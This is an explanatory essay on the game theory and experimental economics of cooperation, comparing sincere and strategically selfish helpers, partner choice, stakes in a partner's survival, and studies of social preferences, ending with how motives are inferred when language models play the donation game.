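The loss depends on the probability q that a partner chooses the sincere helper. Suppose that a sincere and an instrumental agent each give up 1 point to help the same partner, who returns 3 points to only one of them. The sincere agent averages 3q − 1 points and the instrumental agent 2 − 3q. At q = 50%, they earn 0.5 each. At q = 65%, the sincere agent earns 0.95 and the instrumental one 0.05, and above 67% the instrumental agent would earn more by not helping.

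The sincere agent also helps when nobody can repay it, and each time it loses 1 point that the instrumental agent keeps. With q at 65%, the sincere agent gains 0.9 points more than the instrumental agent on each occasion when repayment is possible, so it comes out ahead if repayment is impossible on fewer than 47% of occasions.

A far-sighted selfish agent could narrow the gap by helping without an immediate return whenever potential partners might find out, and faking concern like this may work for some time. It has no reason to help when it is sure that nobody will ever repay it, but it may be wrong. The altruistic benefactors in the experiment supposedly believed that they would get nothing, yet participants could repay them. A selfish agent with the same belief would have spent nothing and missed that repayment. In such cases, an agent with genuine concern earns more than a far-sighted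 selfish one because its decision to help doesn't depend on an accurate forecast.

This experiment is limited evidence about lasting partnerships because participants met each benefactor only once and could not receive help from them later. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) offers some further support for the idea that people choose partners for their character. Participants preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. This shows a preference for partners who behave fairly, which a selfish agent can also do.

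### When partners stay, guess or have nothing to offer

A partner's threat to leave is credible only if it can expect to earn more elsewhere. In the investment game, a partner that invests 2 with an agent that invests 1 receives 1 point. If it refuses, it receives 2 points when it finds another high investor and 0 otherwise, so it should refuse only if its chance of finding one is above 50%. When the chance is lower, a selfish agent can invest 1 and keep its partner. Long searches also make leaving less worthwhile, so they can keep exploited partners from leaving as well as discourage agents from exploiting one partner after another.

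Poor information also weakens choice when partners sometimes misjudge high investors as well as low ones. An agent with a single chance then gains from investing 2 instead of 1 only if doing so makes partners at least 1.25 times as likely to accept it. Reports from others can help. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes an experiment in which people cooperated more when others could select them, and cooperators passed on more honest messages than defectors did. But partners who can't tell which messages come from cooperators may still reject the wrong people.

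Being chosen must also bring some benefit. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports an experiment in which people invested no more when they could be chosen than when they were only observed, possibly because the chosen person received money only if the new partner decided to send some. In Barclay's experiment, the chosen person received a new endowment directly.

Besides generosity, wealth and productivity can make a partner attractive. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, studied 336 people in groups of eight, some of whom had more money or produced more with each contribution, and found that partner choice could increase the inequality between them. An agent with little to offer may therefore lose its partners to richer or more productive rivals, even if it cares a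 great deal about its partners' payoffs.

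## Helping a partner whose future strength one depends on

In the partner-choice studies, helpers benefited because someone noticed their help, and some partners also cared about the motive. An agent can also gain from help that its partner never notices. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of a tree that shades the organisms beneath it. Protecting the tree preserves their shade, so they benefit even though the tree can't recognise or return the help.

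### The survival condition

Suppose that an agent's partner is in danger and will survive with probability p. The agent can pay c to raise this probability to q, and a surviving partner is worth V to the agent over the rest of their relationship. The agent expects pV if it does nothing and qV − c if it helps, so helping pays when

(q − p)V > c.

Let c = 1, p = 0.6 and q = 0.9. If V = 4, the help is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the agent, which is more than c, so the agent gains by helping. If V = 3, the help is worth only 0.9, so helping would leave it worse off.

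Raising a partner's chance of survival from 0 to 0.3 is worth as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, because only the change in probability matters. But a partner in desperate trouble may be worth less afterwards if it survives too weak to contribute much. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called a version of this problem the "Banker's Paradox", in which the people who most need help are the worst credit risks.

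The value V often comes from an existing exchange of help. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a partner that returns help is worth 2 points a round, so V = 2/(1 − w). This is 4 when w = 0.5 and 3 when w = 1/3. The rescue in the example benefits the agent when w is above 0.4, while cooperating with a Grim partner is worthwhile from w = 1/3. Between those values, a selfish agent should cooperate with its partner in ordinary rounds but not give up 1 point to rescue it. At w = 0.9, the partner is worth 20 points, and the agent should give up as many as 6 for the same rescue.

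### How a stake differs from a weight

Suppose survival is worth 10 points to the partner itself. The rescue then gives the partner 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average and costs the agent 1, as help does in the donation game. For each point the partner gains, the agent gets back V/10, which is 0.4 when V = 4 and 0.3 when V = 3. The agent should help when this return exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for α, so a selfish agent that plans ahead can behave like a short-sighted one with an α of 0.4.

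The two agents behave differently when the partner is safe. An agent with an α of 0.4 would still give up 1 point to give its partner 3. The selfish agent would not, because the gift wouldn't make the partner any more likely to survive. Barclay describes a series of experiments, run with Pleasant, that tested this difference. Subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and could sometimes help the other player anonymously after a round. They were more willing to help a cooperative partner when this kept the partner in the experiment than when it only increased the partner's earnings. They made no such distinction for defectors or for people they hadn't played with.

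Selfish foresight is therefore enough to explain this kind of help. A selfish agent with accurate forecasts also earns at least as much as one that is genuinely concerned for its partner, because it makes the same profitable rescues and avoids the unprofitable gifts. A short-sighted selfish agent does worse, since it would let a valuable partner fail in order to save 1 point. Barclay suggests that having a stake in a partner may explain why friends who begin by exchanging favours can end up deeply concerned for each other and stop keeping count.

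### Interdependence among animals and people

Biologists have many names for this kind of dependence. In 1986 Connor called one form pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal gains by helping another because the recipient then does something for its own benefit that also benefits the helper. Some butterfly larvae, for example, feed ants, whose presence protects the larvae from enemies. Roberts wrote in 2005 of one animal's "stake" in another. Other biologists have studied group augmentation, in which members benefit from keeping their group large because larger groups may find food, spot predators or defend themselves better.

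These explanations don't require the animals to be related. Some insects and vertebrates that breed cooperatively live in groups made up mainly of non-relatives (Taborsky, Frommen and Riehl, 2016, *Correlated pay-offs are key to cooperation*). Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that human cooperation began with collaboration that benefited everyone involved, rather than with altruism. They argue that early humans came to depend on foraging together, so a person whose partner was injured might also go hungry. They also argue that people selected against cheaters, so their explanation relies on partner choice as well as dependence.

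Recent work often uses the term "fitness interdependence", as in Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*. Barclay considers the term slightly misleading because fitness includes how many offspring an animal has. An animal has a stake in its partner's ability to cooperate, but not usually in the number of its partner's offspring. The offspring would matter to it if the partnership continued into the next generation.

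### Investing in a partner's capacity

Investing in a partner may make it more useful even when it is in no danger. *Strategic Ethics* (Attanasi, Boun My and colleagues, 2019) studies a two-stage game in which each of two agents first decides how much to invest in the other's capacity to benefit from their combined efforts, and then decides how much effort to make.

The following simplified version uses payoffs invented for illustration. Each agent invests an amount g between 0 and 1 and then makes an effort e. If its partner invests g′ and makes an effort e′, the agent receives

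e × (1 + ½·g′·e′) − e²/2 − g²/4.

The first term is the return on the agent's effort. The partner's effort adds to this return only if the partner has also invested in the agent's capacity. The other terms are the costs of effort and investment. In the second stage, each agent maximises its own payoff by choosing an effort of 1 + ½·g′·e′. The table gives the resulting payoffs, with the agent's own first.

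| | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent invests 1** | 1.75, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.125 |
| **Agent invests 0** | 1.125, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose the partner invests 1. If the agent invests nothing, the partner makes an effort of 1 and the agent earns 1.125. If the agent also invests 1, the partner gains more from working and raises its effort to 2. The partner's extra effort makes the agent's own effort more productive, as extra output did in the production game, and the agent earns 1.75 after subtracting 0.25 for the investment.

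If the partner invests nothing, the agent has no capacity to benefit from the partner's extra effort, so its investment is wasted. The example therefore has three symmetric equilibria:

- Neither agent invests, and each earns 0.5.
- Each invests about 0.53 and earns about 0.86.
- Both invest 1, and each earns 1.75.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. If both agents expect slightly less investment than 0.53, each prefers to invest still less, and they end up at zero. If they expect slightly more, they end up at 1. A full investment costs 0.25 in this example. If it cost more than about 0.67, the two better equilibria would disappear.

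Attanasi and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Not investing is an equilibrium whatever the cost of investing. If that cost is low enough, there are two more equilibria, an unstable one with some investment and a stable one in which both agents invest all they can. Each agent does better in either of these than in the equilibrium without investment. Agents in the model get no direct satisfaction from giving, which excludes genuine altruism. The researchers also separate the return on investment from reputation, where an agent behaves well now so that others will treat it better later.

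Selfish agents can still get stuck investing nothing. In the simplified example, a farsighted agent that plays repeatedly could escape by investing 1 before its partner invests anything. This lowers its payoff in that game from 0.5 to 0.25. If the partner then chooses its best reply to this investment, both earn 1.75 from the next game on.

Attanasi and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment. When investing was cheap enough, subjects settled on investing, and they made more effort when either player had invested more. These results held regardless of subjects' aversion to risk or inequality, and the researchers concluded that the investment was purely strategic.

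That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Someone can care about a partner's payoff without disliking inequality, and in the simplified example an agent with any positive α would invest something even if its partner invested nothing. *Complementarity in the Private Provision of Public Goods* reports a related experiment in which subjects chose how much to contribute to a shared good. They settled on full contribution when this was an equilibrium, as selfish players might. But they also kept contributing when contributions were fairly strong complements and contributing nothing was the only equilibrium. Some subjects maximised their earnings given what they expected from others. Others identified the most profitable choice but deliberately gave up money to be altruistic or competitive.

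### Gifts that depend on need

Two agents that may each need rescuing can protect each other through need-based transfers. An agent gives to its partner when the partner would otherwise fail and the agent can spare the gift, and the recipient owes nothing in return.

Suppose two herders each face a 20% chance of disaster every year. A herder struck by disaster loses everything unless the other gives up animals worth one year's income. Disasters strike the two independently, and if both are struck in the same year, neither can help the other.

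A herder alone can expect four more years of income. Two herders who help each other are ruined only if disaster strikes both in the same year. The chance of that is 4% a year, so each can expect 24 more years of income. On average, each makes four gifts over that time, which leaves 20 years' income. Their chance of lasting ten years is 66%, compared with 11% for a herder alone.

If one herder is struck and the other refuses to help, the refuser saves one year's income now but loses 16 years' expected income, because the expected total falls from 20 years' worth to 4. Earlier gifts don't affect this calculation. A herder who refused to help because the other hadn't repaid the last gift would give up a valuable partner to enforce a small debt.

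The arrangement depends on the herders verifying each other's need, because a herder gains a year's income from each false claim that succeeds. It also depends on the two herders facing different risks, because neither could insure the other if every disaster struck both.

### When the partner can be replaced

An agent has less reason to rescue its partner if someone else could take the partner's place. Let f be the chance that the agent can find an equally good replacement if its partner is lost. Barclay shows that unseen help then pays when

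(1 − f)(q − p)V > c.

With the other numbers as before, the rescue is worthwhile only if f is below 17% when V = 4, or below 83% when V = 20. If the agent is sure to find a replacement, an unseen rescue isn't worth any cost.

Replacements have the opposite effect on help when others see it and treat a refusal as a defection. The table shows the most a selfish agent with V = 4 should give up for the rescue. In the last two columns, the partner and the possible replacement both see whether the agent helps. If they treat a refusal as a defection, they never cooperate with the agent after it refuses.

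| Chance of a replacement (f) | Nobody sees the help | A refusal counts as defection half the time | A refusal always counts as defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With these numbers, replacements therefore increase the incentive to help visibly only if the chance that observers will punish a refusal is above 75%. When replacements are easy to find, an agent may look generous in public but let its partner fail when nobody is watching.

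In Barclay's experiments with Pleasant, people were less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available than when there was only a bad one or none. Barclay also cites as tentative support a survey in the United States and Japan, which found that people who could change relationships more easily trusted others more in general but weren't closer to their friends.

The agent's stake in its partner's survival can even be negative. Suppose the agent can't leave its present partner, which is worth 4, but would find one worth 6 if that partner failed. Raising the partner's chance of survival by 0.3 then lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.6. A selfish agent would refuse to help even if helping took no effort or resources. Joint projects, contracts and shared homes make partners harder to replace, so they give each side more reason to keep the other well.

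### When several agents depend on the same partner

A different problem arises when several agents depend on the same partner. Suppose that any one of them can rescue the partner in the example by giving up 1 point, and that each would gain 1.2 points from the rescue. Any of them would give up the point if it were the only agent, but each would rather keep its point and let another agent rescue the partner. This is known as a volunteer's dilemma.

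In some equilibria, one agent always helps and the others never do. But if the agents can't agree on who should help, each may help with some probability. In the symmetric equilibrium, this probability makes helping and waiting equally profitable. The chance that at least one of them helps is then as follows.

| Agents that depend on the partner | Each values the partner at 4 | Each values the partner at 20 |
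|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% |
| 10 | 18% | 86% |

The partner is less likely to receive help when more agents depend on it. If a rescuer had to give up 2 points instead of 1, no agent with V = 4 would rescue the partner on its own, even though ten such agents would gain 12 points in total.

Unequal stakes make it clearer who will pay to help a partner. If one agent values the partner at 20 and the others value it at 3, each of the others would get back only 0.9 from paying 1, so they won't pay. The first agent makes a net gain of 5 by paying, and the others each receive 0.9 without paying.

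## Experiments on people that separate strategy from genuine concern

A selfish person who plans ahead and a person who cares about her partner often act the same way. Both return help to a partner who may help again, and both may rescue a partner they depend on. Economists have tried to find out which kind most people resemble. This requires an exact description of caring and games in which the two kinds would act differently.

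### Models of social preferences

The simplest model of genuine concern is altruism, which puts a constant weight α on the partner's payoff. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) point out in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* that a concern for efficiency, meaning the players' total payoff, is equivalent to altruism.

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a player who dislikes inequality in either direction. If the player receives x and the partner receives y, the player values the outcome at

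x − guilt × (x − y) when ahead

x − envy × (y − x) when behind.

Economists usually write envy as α and guilt as β, but this α and β are not the two forms of the weight on a partner's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt later argued that the results of many experiments fit a population in which some people have an envy of 2 and a guilt of 0.6, and the rest care only about money. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player with that envy and guilt values the outcomes as follows.

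| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 − 2 × 4 = −9 |
| **Player defects** | 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 | 0 |

An inequality-averse player wants to return cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. An agent that puts a fixed weight α on its partner's payoff can't want both in the donation game, but the inequality-averse player can because its concern for its partner changes sign. When it is ahead, a guilt of 0.6 works like an α of 1.5, and when it is behind, an envy of 2 works like an α of −2/3. The envy also makes it cautious, so in a single game it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 87% likely to cooperate.

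The main evidence for such preferences comes from games that people play once. In the dictator game, one person divides money with another, who has no say. Dreber and colleagues gave people $6 each to divide with a stranger; 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Earlier studies found that people who give more in this game also give more to charity and are more likely to return money that reaches them in a misaddressed envelope. In the ultimatum game, the second person can reject the division, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who rejects 4 points out of 20 gives up those 4 points to remove a 12-point gap, which the model explains by an envy above 1/3.

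Generosity in these games depends heavily on the rules. For example, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that people gave less when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Many people still give up money when the game offers them no return, but this doesn't show that the same preference makes them cooperate when there is a return.

### How to separate the motives

An experimenter can change the game in a way that matters to a selfish planner but not to a person with genuine concern, or the reverse.

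| Change to the game | Selfish planner | Person with genuine concern |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all future rounds | Stops helping | Still helps |
| Reveal a second meeting only after the first | Doesn't help at the first | Helps at the first |
| Hide the giver's identity | Stops giving | Still gives |
| Replace the partner with a computer that follows a known rule | Plays whatever earns the most | Has nobody to care about, so plays like the planner |
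| Announce the last round | Defects in it | May still cooperate |

These predictions assume that people understand the game. A selfish person who makes a mistake, or who follows a habit from ordinary life, may help when helping earns her nothing, and so seem to care about her partner. The computer partner is useful partly because it shows how often people make such mistakes.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

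Dreber and colleagues compared generosity towards a stranger with cooperation in repeated play. They analysed the choices of 278 people, who each played about 11 repeated donation games, each with a new partner. Helping cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. To imitate accidents, the computer reversed one move in eight, and the partner couldn't tell a reversed move from an intended one.

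Without the reversals, selfish players could sustain cooperation in all four versions, because 7/8 is greater than c/b even when help is worth only 3 units. With the reversals, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in the 3-unit version, while the other three still have cooperative equilibria. In the last four games of each session, 54% of first moves were cooperative in the 3-unit version, compared with 75–79% in the others.

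At the end of the session, participants played a dictator game, in which they could give money to a stranger. In the least rewarding version, people who gave money had cooperated significantly more over all rounds than people who gave nothing. In the other versions, the estimated difference was just over a quarter as large and not significantly different from zero. If anything, people who gave nothing in those versions were slightly less likely to be permanent defectors, as one would expect if they were selfish and had noticed that cooperating earned more.

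The contrast between the versions is tentative, because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for age, gender, field of study and attitude to risk. The dictator game measures unconditional generosity to a stranger, so it may also miss people who care about a partner only after the partner has treated them well. Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out preferences based on reciprocity or intentions.

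The researchers also tested whether social preferences could explain people's strategies. When help was worth 8 units, defecting only after two defections in a row earned the most money, because it kept a single accidental defection from setting off retaliation. This strategy earned an average of 29.7 units against the strategies other subjects used, and about 20% of people played it. Inequality-averse people would favour a version of Tit for Tat that defects first, but nobody seems to have played it. An α of 0.22 fits the level of cooperation fairly well in the least rewarding version of the game but predicts too much cooperation in the most rewarding one.

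The largest departure from selfish play in that version was too much defection. An estimated 23% of people always defected, although this earned them only 21.0 units. Dreber and colleagues suggest that they never learned how many of their partners would have returned cooperation. These people would have earned more by better predicting how their partners would respond, even if they didn't care about their partners' payoffs.

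In the same study, at least three quarters of people rated long-run earnings as a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the other player. People may not report their motives accurately, but their ratings were consistent with their choices. Wanting to earn the most points predicted cooperation in every version, but wanting to help the other player earn points did not predict it in any.

Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested inequality aversion more directly with 770 students. In one of their repeated games, mutual cooperation paid 9 points to one player and 6 to the other, and in a second it paid 6 to each. In both games, mutual defection paid 3 to each, and when only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0.

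A selfish player who gets 6 points from cooperation has the same reasons to cooperate in both games. An envious player has less reason to cooperate when the outcome is unequal, because that outcome is worth only 6 − 3 × envy to them. With an envy of 1.2, the median in an earlier study, it is worth 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual defection. Steady cooperation would then not be worthwhile, however likely further rounds were.

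People nevertheless cooperated about equally often in the two games. When the chance of another round was 10%, 12% of first moves were cooperative with unequal payoffs and 11% with equal ones. When the chance was 80%, 32% and 34% were. Envy, which Bland and colleagues had measured beforehand with an ultimatum game, didn't predict who cooperated, but guilt did. In short games, a person with a guilt of 1 was about 15 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a person with a guilt of 0. In long games, the estimated difference was 9 points over all matches, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and 16 points in the last five matches.

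This partly conflicts with Dreber and colleagues' result, because the longer games did have cooperative equilibria. Concern may therefore make some people more willing to cooperate even when selfish players could also cooperate. But it doesn't explain how cooperation changes with the payoffs and the length of the game, which was largely predictable from self-interest in both studies.

### When the second meeting is a surprise

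Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had pairs play a trust game twice. The sender and the responder each start with 100 units. The sender can send any part of hers, the experimenters triple it, and the responder decides how much to return. Each of the 196 participants played once with each of four partners and then met the same four again. Half the groups knew about the second meetings from the start. The others learned of them only after the first meetings.

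| | Second meeting announced | Second meeting a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted responders who returned more than they were sent, first meeting | 73% | 53% |
| The same, second meeting | 34% | 62% |
| Pairs that cooperated at both meetings | 26% | 35% |
| Sender's average gain over both meetings | 28 units | 22 units |
| Responder's average gain over both meetings | 186 units | 207 units |

The first row shows the effect of strategy. Knowing there would be a second meeting led more responders to return a profit at the first. Many of them stopped at the second meeting, when they had nothing left to gain. About half of the responders who expected no second meeting returned a profit, and this share didn't fall when they met again.

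Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that strategic incentives can crowd out genuine reciprocity, since more pairs cooperated throughout when the second meeting was a surprise. However, the gains in the last two rows, which follow from the average amounts that people sent and returned, show that senders earned slightly more when the second meeting was announced. What strategic responders returned at the first meeting outweighed what they kept at the second. A sender who cares only about her total payoff may therefore do better with partners who have a selfish reason to behave well for a while. Johnsen and Kvaløy didn't test whether these differences in earnings could be due to chance.

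Responders seem to have earned more by being sincere. For each extra unit a responder returned at the first meeting, the sender sent on average 0.37 more units at the second meeting if it had been announced, and 0.49 more if it was a surprise. After tripling, the responder received about 1.1 and 1.5 units. A selfish responder who expected no second meeting would have returned nothing, and on these figures would have missed a 50% gain on each unit. These figures are correlations, because nobody assigned the amounts at random. The second meeting may also not have been a complete surprise, since the instructions had told everyone that the experiment had a second part. Still, sincere helpers had the same advantage in Liao and colleagues' experiment on choosing a benefactor, because they helped when a strategic person would have wrongly thought it pointless.

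### Gifts to friends

Partners in laboratory experiments are usually strangers, but many repeated interactions are between friends. *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (2009), by Stephen Leider, Markus Möbius and colleagues, reports an online field experiment in which students played dictator games with their friends and with random students from the same network. In some games, but not others, the recipient would learn who had made the gift.

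Gifts to random strangers measure general altruism. If people give more to a friend who won't learn who the giver was, the difference measures altruism towards friends in particular. If they give still more when the friend will find out, the further difference measures the value of future favours. Leider and colleagues found that friendship alone raised giving by 52% compared with strangers. When a gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver, the prospect of future interaction added another 24%.

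That condition fits a selfish exchange of favours, since two friends who take turns giving come out ahead only if each gift creates value. But the effect of altruism was about twice as large. The experiment separates the two motives only if givers believed they were anonymous, because someone who planned to tell her friend afterwards could still hope for a favour in return. The comparison also doesn't show how the friendships began. A person may come to care about a friend because years of exchanging favours have gone well, as Barclay suggests.

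### When cooperation in the last round is nearly free

Selfish players should defect in a round they know is the last, but they may still cooperate earlier. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that if a selfish player thinks her partner might be a conditional cooperator, she can profit by pretending to be one until near the end. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tested this by letting people choose one move to use if the current round was the last and another if it was not. They found that most of the cooperation was strategic.

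In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty instead lowered the stakes in the last round. In the main sessions, 90 students played eight games of five rounds each. In the first round, two players who both cooperated got 2,000 units each, and two who both defected got 1,200 each. If only one defected, the defector got 2,600 and the cooperator got 200. After every round, all payoffs fell to three quarters of their previous value in some sessions and to one quarter in others.

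| Payoffs fall each round to | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 5 | What a cooperator gives up in round 5 if the partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 41% | 12% | 190 units (63 Canadian cents) |
| One quarter | 27% | 23% | 2.3 units (under 1 cent) |

When future payoffs shrink quickly, a selfish planner cooperates less at the start, and so did people. The planner should never cooperate in round 5, yet almost a quarter of people did when cooperating barely reduced their own payoff. A fixed weight α on the partner's payoff can't explain why cooperation in that round was more common than in the other sessions, because the partner's gain shrinks along with the player's own loss.

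The pattern fits a bonus from mutual cooperation, a satisfaction that stays the same when the money shrinks. In Chakraborty's model, this bonus is called "efficiency-seeking" and is worth about 300 units. With that bonus, a player in round 5 of a slow session should cooperate if she thinks her partner is at least 74% likely to cooperate, while in a fast session the minimum is only about 1%.

Chakraborty's estimates divide the population as follows:

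- 40–49% are selfish.
- 36–45% are efficiency-seeking.
- 6–20% are altruistic, with a constant α.
- 1–4% act from duty, meaning that they get a fixed satisfaction from cooperating whatever the partner does.

By this count, more than half of people have some social preference, but only the third group gives weight to the partner's payoff in the strict sense. The estimates also depend on the model's four types, none of which includes reciprocity.

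Cooperating in round 5 is limited evidence of willingness to sacrifice, because switching would have earned a player less than a cent. She may have kept cooperating because so small a gain wasn't worth thinking about. Chakraborty argues that players weren't merely careless, since random choices would produce cooperation at most half the time, and 93% of players in the fast sessions cooperated in round 5 after both had cooperated in round 4. That rules out random choice, but players could still have been copying their partner's last move out of habit.

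### What people do against a known machine

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play a computer and told them it follows Grim, so there was no uncertainty about its strategy and nobody to care about. Mutual cooperation earned 75 points, mutual defection earned 30, and defecting while the computer cooperated earned 120. With these payoffs, it is best to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round is above 0.5, and to defect in every round otherwise.

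Each person played 24 games, four at each of six probabilities of another round. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% when that probability was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. People respond much less to this probability when their partners are human, so part of their apparent reluctance to cooperate in ordinary experiments is probably doubt about what the partner will do.

People still made many mistakes, cooperating too much in some games and too little in others. They cooperated in 48% of first rounds, although this was profitable in only a third of the games. When the chance of another round was 0.7, defecting immediately earned an expected 190 points, compared with 250 for steady cooperation. Just over half the participants cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which is useless because Grim defects in every round after its partner's first defection. People with higher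 scores on a test of cognitive reflection cooperated after defecting less often and earned more. But they were also more likely to defect after a run of cooperation, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round.

Unprofitable cooperation is therefore weak evidence that people care about their partners' payoffs unless the experiment also measures how often people cooperate unprofitably with a machine. This comparison could especially weaken the evidence from one-shot games, where experimenters tend to interpret any cooperation as a social preference.

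### Why people refuse extortion

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer without telling them what their opponent was. The program was either extortionate or generous, in a strong or a mild version. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data because selfish learning and a concern for fairness lead to different predictions. The table shows the long-run average payoffs per round that follow from the two strong programs, in euro cents, with the student's payoff first.

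| | Student always cooperates | Student never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program | 19, 37 | 10, 10 |
| Generous program | 30, 30 | 22, 7 |

In both cases, a student's own payoff rose by a third of a cent for every cent the student added to the program's payoff. A selfish student should therefore learn to cooperate with both programs. A student who wants equal payoffs should cooperate with the generous program but defect against the extortionate one.

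In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with each program. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. With the mild programs, the difference over all rounds was smaller and could have been due to chance. A student who never cooperated with the strong extortionate program would have earned about €6 over the 60 rounds, compared with about €11.50 for one who always cooperated.

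Part of the gap may come from how hard it was to discover that cooperating earned more. The extortionate program never cooperated after a student had defected, so a student stuck in mutual defection had to cooperate for nothing before seeing any response. The generous program sometimes cooperated even after a defection. But in a separate 2016 experiment by Bin Xu and colleagues, people who knew in advance that they were playing a computer cooperated equally with both kinds of program, which suggests that this difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

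McAvoy and colleagues conclude that fairness matters to people in these games. On Fehr and Schmidt's model, an envy above 0.5, equivalent to an α below −1/3, would make a student refuse the strong extortioner. The concern for fairness in this case is therefore a willingness to lose money to reduce the partner's payoff. It must also be more specific than a dislike of inequality, because Bland and colleagues found that unequal payoffs didn't discourage cooperation. The experimenters imposed the inequality in that game, whereas the extortioner's own conduct created the inequality its partners faced. Intrinsic reciprocity, in which unkind treatment lowers the weight on the other's payoff, fits both results better.

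Students might also have refused the extortioner out of self-interest. Refusing costs 9 cents a round, but if a human extortioner gave way and began to cooperate fully, the student would earn 11 cents a round more than by submitting. Over 60 rounds, refusing would pay if the extortioner gave way within about the first 32. Students couldn't know that their opponent would never change, and they knew only that the game would last for many rounds, so they might still have hoped for a change near the end. Refusal may be a sensible bargaining tactic, or a habit that people have acquired because it usually works.

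The result with a known computer doesn't decide between these explanations. People may give in to a computer because they have no reason to resent it, or because they doubt that refusing will change its behavior. A better test would be to tell people that their opponent's strategy is fixed but that a real person collects its earnings. Someone who refuses only to change the opponent's behavior would then give in, while someone who resents unfair treatment might still refuse.

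### Binmore's objection

Ken Binmore, a game theorist, applies a similar argument to most of the evidence for social preferences. In *Does Game Theory Work?* (2007) and other work, he argues that people bring into the laboratory social norms that suit the repeated games of ordinary life. A person in an unfamiliar one-shot game therefore behaves at first as if she might meet the other players again. Binmore attributes these first choices to habit rather than a stable preference, and expects her to play more selfishly if the stakes are high enough and she has time to learn.

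Binmore and Avner Shaked also criticised the inequality model itself in 2010, arguing that its supporters had been too selective in choosing numbers and experiments. Fehr and Schmidt defended the model the same year. Dreber and colleagues applied the model using the numbers that Fehr and Schmidt defended, and found that it predicted people's strategies in repeated play no better than assuming selfishness did.

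Some other evidence also supports Binmore. In Chakraborty's sessions with quickly falling payoffs, first-round cooperation dropped from 48% in the first game to 10% in the eighth. It fell by about 3 percentage points with each new match in Bland and colleagues' short games, but didn't fall in the long games, where selfish players could sustain it. The unprofitable cooperation with Duffy and colleagues' robots also looks more like habit or error than kindness.

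Other results are harder to explain as habits that people unlearn. Leider and colleagues' students distinguished between friends and strangers even when neither would know who had given the money, so their gifts reflected more than a general norm of generosity. In Chakraborty's fast sessions, 25% of people still cooperated in the last round of the eighth game, after seven games in which they could have learned that it brought nothing back. Experience seems to have eliminated most first-round cooperation but left much of the last-round cooperation, perhaps because the latter cost less. A first-round cooperator gave up 600 units, or C$2, if her partner cooperated and that game counted for payment, while a last-round cooperator gave up less than a cent. Eight games may be too few to tell whether the remaining cooperation would also have disappeared.

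## Language models and the problem of reading motives from behaviour

Binmore suspected that people's apparent preferences are often habits. The same doubt applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These models learn from human writing, including writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and can play the game when a researcher describes it in text. They can't spend what they win, so their payoff is only a number of points. In some experiments, researchers instruct them to collect as many points as possible.

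### What steady cooperation reveals

Suppose an observer watches an agent play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The partner follows Grim, the chance of another round is 0.9, and the agent helps every time. A selfish agent with foresight would also help, because it would earn 20 on average instead of 3. But if the observer assumes that the agent looks only one round ahead, helping is worth −1 + 3α to the agent, where α is the weight it gives its partner's payoff. The observer then infers that α is at least 1/3, although the true value may be 0.

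An observer who assumes the agent looks ahead reaches a different conclusion. An agent with weight α values steady cooperation at 20(1 + α) in total. If it defects, it values the first round at 3 − α, because its partner loses 1, and the later rounds of mutual defection at 0. It therefore cooperates when 20(1 + α) ≥ 3 − α, which holds for any α above about −0.81, so even a rather spiteful agent would help this partner.

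| Chance of another round that the observer assumes the agent considers | Lowest α consistent with steady help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 |

The agent's moves are the same in every row. Only the observer's assumption changes.

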